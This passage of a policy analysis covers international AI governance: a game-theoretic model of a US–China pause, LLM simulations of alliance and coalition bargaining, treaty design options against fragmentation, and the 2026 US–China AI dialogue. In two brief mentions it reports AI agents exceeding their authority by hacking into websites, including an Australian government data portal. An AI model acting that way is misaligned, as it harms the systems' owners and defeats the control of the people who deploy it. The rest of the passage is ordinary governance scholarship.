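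The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They decide whether to enter an agreement, how much to spend on monitoring and whether to advance in secret. Capability is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower begins at about −0.058, and its progress each month is

own research + 0.106 × the gap between the two countries

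The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. At the start, the follower gains about 0.0014 a month from its own research and about 0.0062 from the leader's knowledge. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At its starting speed it would need less than eight, but it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After 24 months in which both countries comply, each has 16 times its initial computing power, which makes research four times as fast at any given level of capability. The gap between the countries has not changed, but if the follower started cheating at that point, it would catch up in 5.74 months. The leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond as it would have had at the start of the pause.

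A shorter response time makes cheating more tempting, so the countries need more monitoring to deter it. The agreement can last only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the response time falls below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
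|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified, matched safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation fails from the start |

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, nearly twice as long as the best of these cases. A pause would be harder to sustain if the countries had more equal computing power. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Acquiring more chips would therefore give China a stronger incentive to break the pause, even if neither government changed its mind about the danger.

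The figures in months are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, and they include a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The model fixes the time to respond to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months, and cooperation would end sooner if that time shrank too. In the model, monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets, although fear of exposure is one of the main reasons governments resist inspections. Even when an agreement is possible, the model has another equilibrium in which both countries race.

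The model contains no dispute over values, but if a country had to accept a clause it disliked to get the pause, it would gain less from cooperating and would be willing to pay for less monitoring. The agreement would then fail earlier. A values clause might do little visible harm in the first year but cause the agreement to fail in the second, when monitoring had become more expensive.

### Agents that merge around a compromise text

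Gan's countries either cooperate or race, and never have to agree on wording. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates the search for a text that agents can agree on. Each agent has an ideal document, represented as a point in space, and starts in its own coalition. A mediator repeatedly picks a coalition and its nearest neighbour and proposes a compromise weighted by their sizes. For example, if a coalition of three agents has a text at 0 and a lone agent has one at 1, the mediator proposes 0.25.

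Each agent votes on whether to move to the new text. In the simplest version, an agent accepts any text closer to its ideal than the status quo. Other versions let agents accept a worse text with some probability, or require enough members of a coalition to approve before any can leave. An earlier model by Elkind and colleagues let agents move only to coalitions at least as large as their current one, which guaranteed the process would settle. Briman and colleagues dropped that restriction. In their simulations, with both points on a plane and actual texts, the agents still converged on a document that a majority supported and that improved on the status quo.

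This is less encouraging for negotiators than it looks, because the simulation stops as soon as one coalition contains a majority. In the six-state example, it could stop when the four majority states had come together and count the outcome as convergence, although in diplomacy it would be a split, with the two minority states still outside. The model also allows a threshold of a supermajority or full consensus, and a study of AI treaties would need one of those settings.

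The voting rule also makes agreement easier than it would be among states. Because an agent compares a proposed text with the status quo, it can accept a compromise that is worse for it than the text its coalition already has. The agents' preferences depend only on how far a text is from their ideal, so the model leaves out both the benefit of a larger membership and the temptation to stay outside the agreement.

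For real documents, the researchers used a language tool that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together. But similar wording is a poor guide to political distance. Adding one reference to gender equality would probably leave a draft very close to the original, yet the Trump administration distanced itself from UN resolutions over such phrases. A mediator that relied on these distances could keep proposing texts that looked like small concessions but that one government could never sign.

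### Language models as allies under pressure

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on cohesion among allies, though it is about territory, not AI. It simulates the American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a fellow member of NATO. Eight language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games, producing 108,120 actions, or 30 per game. The study varied the prompts, for instance by emphasising possible American coercion or Greenland's legal right to self-determination, and ran some games in Danish and Mandarin.

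All eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. In the English games, prompts about international law and self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of games, and only with three of the eight models. The coercion prompt halved the chance of any peaceful settlement.

Adl and Williams treat the crisis as two collective action problems. The allies have to settle who controls the Arctic and enforce the rule that allies do not coerce each other. Most may support the rule but hope that another ally will confront the United States. In their theory, enforcement works only if enough allies take part, so an alliance that deters outsiders well may still fail to restrain its strongest member. An AI coalition led by one supplier of chips could have the same weakness, since any member that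 objected to the supplier's conduct would risk losing its access to chips.

The results are still weak evidence about whether an AI agreement would hold. Escalation is different from a loss of cohesion, because allies can quarrel bitterly and stay in the same alliance. Control of an island is also harder to share than a safety rule. Language models, unlike governments, have no voters, armies or companies to protect, and they lose nothing if an alliance collapses. A prompt about international law may reduce escalation by steering the model toward a lawful answer, whereas a government would already know the law and might have decided to ignore it.

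The choice of model also affects the outcome. Adl and Williams found that Chinese-made models gave systematically different weight to power than Western-made ones, so a result for "the United States" depends partly on which company built the model playing it. Adl and Williams also cite research that found models to be less like humans in Arctic sovereignty scenarios than in the other scenarios tested. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study of conflict, says its main aim is not to claim that models behave as states do.

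The Greenland study's history of the Arctic is arguably more relevant to AI summits than its games are. States had often put aside disputes over sovereignty in the Arctic Council to work on science and the environment. But in 2019 a ministerial meeting of the council ended without a joint declaration, against long-standing practice, because the United States objected to language about climate change.

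An older simulation, *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), shows a different problem with using models. GPT-4 played the powers of the First World War in seven runs, and in every run Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Serbia with Russia. GPT-4 had been trained on texts that describe what happened in 1914, so it may have identified the situation and repeated the history. Its apparently better record than landscape theory's is therefore not evidence that it would predict alliances in a new dispute.

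*NomicLaw* (2025) is closer in subject, because its language models write rules for AI. In each of five rounds, every model proposes a rule for a given case, defends it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points and a tied one earns 5. The models have no assigned ideology or national interests. Models that lose a vote also cannot leave and form a separate group, so the game cannot produce blocs.

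### A test with and without the disputed clause

A proper test would give several groups of players the same AI safety agreement to negotiate, and add a disputed clause for some groups chosen at random. Each team in a group would represent a state and could sign, refuse, leave later or form a smaller agreement with others. The organisers would record how membership and the safety rules changed. A clause on state surveillance would work well because governments already disagree about it.

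A third set of groups should receive a clause about money that players dislike just as much, such as one on who pays for inspections. This third version is needed because any additional quarrel might break up a negotiation.

| Text under negotiation | What the researchers would learn |
|---|---|
| Safety rules only | How often agreements split anyway |
| Safety rules and a clause on surveillance | Whether a dispute over values causes more splits |
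| Safety rules and a clause on sharing costs | Whether a dispute over money has the same effect |

If the surveillance clause alone raised the number of splits, that would be good evidence that values matter in themselves. If both clauses raised it equally, the subject of the dispute would seem to matter less than its intensity. Organisers could also let some groups trade money or chips for concessions, to see whether people actually find the bargains that are possible in the six-state example.

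The main obstacle is the number of games needed. Suppose that 20 percent of agreements split without the surveillance clause and 50 percent split with it. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 39 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Intelligence Rising took four years to reach 43 games in total. If the clause raised the rate only from 20 to 30 percent, researchers would need more than 290 games of each version. That is possible only with short games and players who are easy to find, such as students.

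A student who plays China for an afternoon can defend sovereignty without caring about it, so students may settle disputes over values too easily. The organisers could ask players beforehand what they think about surveillance and give them roles that match. Former diplomats would know better what their governments would accept, but few would be available.

Language models could supply thousands of runs at little cost. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), a simulator of policy debates, gives each debater a fixed outlook, such as a focus on security, and can assign different models to different debaters. Both features are worth borrowing for a study of AI agreements, which should also rotate the models among the countries, so that a model's tendencies are not mistaken for a country's position, and use invented country names, so that the models cannot simply repeat familiar diplomacy. But more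 runs only give a more precise measure of how the models behave, so they would be most useful for finding the versions of the clause worth testing on people.

As a last step, the organisers could withdraw the values clause and let the states that had left rejoin. If those states came back, the clause had probably kept them out, and a narrower text could reunite the coalition. If they stayed in their new group, the split would have given them new reasons to stay apart.

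## What fragmentation costs and which designs limit it

The harm a split does depends on what a single institution would have achieved instead. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared centralised and fragmented regimes in trade, the environment and other fields, and found that neither was better in every respect.

### The case for and against a central body

A central body can resolve contradictions between rules. Environmental treaties have no such body, since nothing requires them to defer to the UN Environment Programme when their mandates overlap. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons only in 2016, almost thirty years after adopting the protocol.

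The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of how much influence a central body can have. It is also a reason for caution, because a strong AI body with a narrow purpose could discourage others from acting on matters it neglects.

Taking part in one body is also cheaper than taking part in many. Many of the hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings and reports. Poorer states and civil society groups suffer most because they cannot send people to every meeting. AI bodies also compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts.

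But large institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, 19 countries needed eight months of talks in 1947 to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, needed 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the Uruguay Round also covered services, farm subsidies and patents, though a central AI body would have to deal with many subjects too. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on a new technology tend to be hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest.

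A central body may also adapt poorly. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its rulemaking in the 1990s. A central body also gives companies a single institution to lobby, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Fragmentation does not reliably prevent such influence, since the most powerful governments and companies can send representatives to every forum.

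Strict rules might also keep out the states that matter most. Negotiators put few legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later withdrew. By contrast, some scholars think the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership helped climate governance because it obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

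Forum shopping can weaken rules, but it can also help states agree on rules when talks stall. When talks on landmines made too little progress in the UN forum on conventional weapons, a group of states negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, outside that forum. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But the United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and Cihon and colleagues note that powerful states, especially the United States, have led most of the successful moves between forums.

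Separate institutions can also come together, as the GATT and many regional and sectoral trade agreements did in the WTO, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues worry most about a central body that fails but survives, because it could block better proposals. They consider this outcome worse than fragmentation. They also concede that institutional structure may be the wrong thing to argue about. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO had American support, and their strength may simply have reflected American power.

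### Whether to accept fragmentation

The largest gap in what international AI agreements cover is military use. The Paris and New Delhi summits and the WAICO treaty dealt only with civilian uses, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña declaration on military AI.

Fragmentation also weakens the pressure on developers. A company can tell each government that competitors face looser rules elsewhere, and it may take some forums less seriously than others. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI companies had joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

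Supporters of fragmentation reply that governments can try different rules and learn from the results, and that small groups of like-minded states can act faster than large ones. They also argue that a system of many institutions is hard to break because, as Cihon and colleagues put it, all the institutions would have to fail at once.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because AI forums depend on the same few governments. If five forums each had a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year, and their failures were unrelated, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 years. But a change in one government can affect several forums at once. After the American government changed in 2025, four forums with different members and purposes had to adjust: the United States refused to sign in Paris, announced its departure from UNESCO and opposed the UN's scientific panel, and the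 network of AI institutes dropped "safety" from its name.

The example of the WTO also offers only limited reassurance, because AI systems would change many times if the institutions meant to govern them took decades to grow together. Cihon and colleagues warn that a few powerful states could shape the outcome because computing power and expertise are so concentrated. Accepting fragmentation is therefore most reasonable where mistakes are small enough for governments to learn from them.

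### Waiting for a crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. In their view, better-designed summits cannot help while the United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers fear losing access to AI, and international bodies lack enforcement powers. A crisis would force governments to decide quickly and make it harder for any one of them to block the others.

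Wilkinson and colleagues cite three precedents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules on how much capital banks must hold. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led governments to strengthen their cyber authorities. Because responses worked best where institutions and expertise already existed, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties in separate modules, agreeing on red lines, setting procedures for shutting models down, and giving the AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

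But three crises that led to action are weak evidence of how often crises do so. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed and accept that crises "have not reliably produced good governance".

An AI crisis could also drive rivals further apart. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments did not have to rule out an attack by a rival before discussing reactor safety.

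Events since the paper appeared in March 2026 give its argument partial support. That year, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, after technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Smaller incidents may therefore be enough to start talks. However, none of these steps is binding, so binding rules may still have to wait for a worse incident.

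Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. He wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start or prolong a war. That work would be useful whether or not Wilkinson and colleagues are right about the politics.

### When separate blocs endanger safety

A split does little damage if each state mostly bears the consequences of its own choices. If one country lets officials use AI to assess welfare claims and another forbids it, each choice helps or harms that country's own citizens. Separate blocs become dangerous when a risk crosses borders and the states that create it are outside the agreement.

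Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a safety rule reduces that to 0.1 percent. If all ten follow the rule, the total risk is about 1 percent. If one does not, the total is about 1.9 percent, and that developer accounts for more than half of it. The total depends on whether every developer of dangerous systems follows an adequate rule and whether rivalry between blocs leads any of them to weaken it, not on how many blocs there are.

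Belonging to the same bloc doesn't guarantee protection either. Australia and the United States are both in the network of AI institutes and in Pax Silica, but an American company's agents got into an Australian government portal. Neither group has rules on how companies must contain their agents.

Therefore, not every dispute needs a remedy. The designs below matter most for the few states whose companies build the most capable models, and each involves a trade-off.

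### Narrow texts and optional protocols

If the dispute is about values, negotiators can limit the text to dangers that every state fears. In the six-state example, this keeps all six states in the agreement unless the majority cares a great deal about including its values.

Identifying shared dangers is also harder than it sounds. The Forbes article lists mass manipulation as a common fear, but some governments may regard as public information policy what others call manipulation. A text that offends nobody can also easily lose its substance. The New Delhi drafters, for example, removed safety along with human rights.

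Negotiators can also put the disputed clause in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that members of the main treaty may join or ignore. Suppose each of the four majority states in the example gains 3 from a text that contains its values.

| Arrangement | Each majority state | Each minority state |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agreements | 7 | 2 |
| One agreement on safety alone | 6 | 6 |
| One agreement on safety, with an optional protocol on values | 9 | 6 |

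The majority prefers a split to a text without its values, but it prefers the protocol to both. The protocol works only if the majority states want to commit themselves. If they want to change the minority's behavior, a protocol the minority can ignore is worth nothing to them.

The UN convention on certain conventional weapons, the forum for talks on autonomous weapons, already works this way. Each of its protocols covers a different kind of weapon, and a state must accept at least two to join. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar proposal for military AI, with separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states might ratify at least some of them.

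Separate texts make bargaining harder, though. A state might accept strict liability as part of a single package to get the testing rules it wants, but it has no reason to do so if it can have the testing rules alone.

### Exemptions and the Council of Europe convention

Negotiators can also keep a disputed obligation in the text and exempt some activities from it. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the most important example. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. They agreed that AI should be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but disagreed about who should have to comply.

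They settled this by allowing different degrees of obligation. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it may apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

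This flexibility mainly addressed conflicts over commercial interests and sovereignty. Governments that did not want to regulate their technology companies by treaty could join the same convention as governments that did, and neither group had to open its intelligence services to outside judgment. As a result, two parties may have quite different obligations regarding the same company, and the convention does least to constrain the agencies with the strongest surveillance powers.

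In the six-state example, an exemption is worth having if only a few states use it. Leaving values aside, suppose the two minority states use an exemption that halves their contribution to safety. Each member then gets 5, which is less than 6 but more than the 4 that the majority would get after a split. If all six states use it, each gets only 3, and the majority would do better in a group of four with no exemption. If every state uses an exemption, the majority should prefer the smaller group when the exemption removes more than a third of each state's contribution.

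A reservation gives similar freedom to one state, which declares on joining that a certain provision will not apply to it or will apply differently. General treaty law forbids reservations that contradict a treaty's object and purpose, but states often disagree about which ones do. The AI convention allows only one kind, for federal states. Its negotiators put the flexibility in the text, so governments knew before signing what the others could avoid.

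The convention's signatories include the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. It takes effect a little over three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that by September 2026 only the EU had deposited its ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The convention can take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

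Some of the delay is probably routine, since ratification may require a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries and new domestic laws. Portfolio also suggests a political reason. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The conference cannot punish anyone, but over time it could turn loose wording into definite expectations, which a government that signed because the text was loose may not want.

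Portfolio uses the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but works mainly as a signal. Signatories gain a reputation for supporting human rights before they have changed anything at home. However, until they decide whether to ratify, they must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

The exemptions probably helped persuade the United States to sign in 2024, but they gave governments much less reason to ratify. The current American administration also opposes what it calls globalist regulation.

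### Minimum participation

A minimum-participation clause, which delays an agreement until enough states have joined, discourages states from leaving compliance to others. In the earlier example of ten identical states, where complying costs 3.5 and gives every state 1, only four join. If the agreement instead requires at least eight members to take effect and exactly eight join, each gets 4.5, and any that leaves gets nothing because the agreement lapses. The total gain is 52, twice as much as with four members, though the two outsiders still get 8 each without complying.

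Like any threat to stop complying, the clause works only if states believe it. They might not, because the other seven would still gain by continuing without the leaver and might lower the threshold to do so. A treaty that is hard to amend makes the threat more believable, but a mistaken threshold is also harder to correct.

To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries accounting for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had backed its bid to join the WTO. The emissions threshold ensured that the treaty covered large emitters, but it helped delay the protocol, adopted in 1997, until 2005 and gave the last state whose ratification was needed a strong bargaining position.

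In AI, a threshold based only on the number of states would be of little use, because most states build no advanced models. Five states can bring the Council of Europe convention into force and three can do so for WAICO, whether or not they build such models. A threshold based on computing power would be more demanding. On the UN figures mentioned earlier, any threshold above 25 percent of the power in the largest AI supercomputers would require the United States to join, and one above 85 percent would require China as well. The higher threshold would protect each country from being bound without the other, but it would also give each a veto.

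### Scientific panels and shared tests

Wilkinson and colleagues report that even allies disagree on basic facts about AI. A scientific panel can help with such disagreements. If it makes no recommendations, an approach the UN panel chose, governments can accept its findings without accepting a policy, but it gives up most of its power to press them to act. The United States still opposed the UN panel because it objected to the UN's role, so leaving out recommendations does not help if the dispute is over who has authority. A panel also cannot help when governments agree on the facts but want different things.

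Mutual recognition of tests requires somewhat more of governments. Each accepts the results of safety tests done in another country but decides for itself what to allow. The OECD has had such a system for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed methods, the other countries accept its data, and non-members such as India and South Africa also take part. This avoids duplicated work and lets each country keep its own standards, so it suits states that disagree about values or guard their sovereignty.

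However, it requires trust in foreign laboratories, and developers may look for the most lenient one. AI test results also go out of date sooner than chemical test results, because a company can change a model after testing it. Governments would need to agree on when a new version requires a new test.

The first step would be to compare testing methods. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not oblige either country to accept the other's results and need not reveal how any particular model works.

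### Talks between the United States and China

A small agreement between rivals avoids most disputes over values because it leaves out the states that would raise them. It can also be very modest. The late 2026 talks between the United States and China are the most important test of this approach.

The US-China AI talks began as part of trade diplomacy. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry says the two sides held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. A few days later, the two presidents met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that this summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

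The US and Chinese governments did not settle on a name for the dialogue, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments have also described other matters differently since then.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
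| Military AI | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control, with no specific limits on military systems |
| Role of the UN | Opposes "globalist regulation" | The UN should be the main channel, alongside talks with Washington |

The difference over the name is probably harmless and may even help, since each leader can present the talks at home in his own terms. A disagreement over what counts as an incident would be more serious. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions are who sits at each end of the channel and whether an incident includes, for example, a stolen model or a market crash. If Washington used the channel to complain about a stolen model and Beijing considered that a trade dispute, officials might stop taking the channel's messages seriously before a real emergency. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the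 channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the understanding on military AI. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander could satisfy the understanding by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. The first reading would allow an AI system to choose many targets after a single human decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

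Trump's announcement of joint guardrails the next day was even vaguer. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them. He said he wanted China to be able to buy only older American chips.

The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced results by early December. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far the talks have produced a forum, a channel of uncertain status and a shared principle, but no published rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

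Holding the dialogue within the trade talks lets the same officials offer concessions on tariffs or chips in return for concessions on AI, much as the majority in the six-state example could pay the minority to stay. But it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. A separate team for the incident channel would reduce that danger.

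Rivals in different blocs can also reach agreements without both superpowers taking part. On 25 November the foreign ministers of China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, United Daily News reports. The Netherlands is in Pax Silica, and the two countries still disagree over chip exports and the Dutch government's takeover of Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The statement sets no limits on military AI, but the two countries agreed to it without first settling those disputes.

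The main drawback of agreements between rivals is that they leave most states out. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in December, hopes to combine the two approaches. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico article, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree an AI "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. His model is Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, although Brown was responding to a crisis that had already happened. An unnamed official familiar with the plan described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could begin without the United States and China, but the pact would need both countries' approval to cover most of the companies that build the most advanced models.
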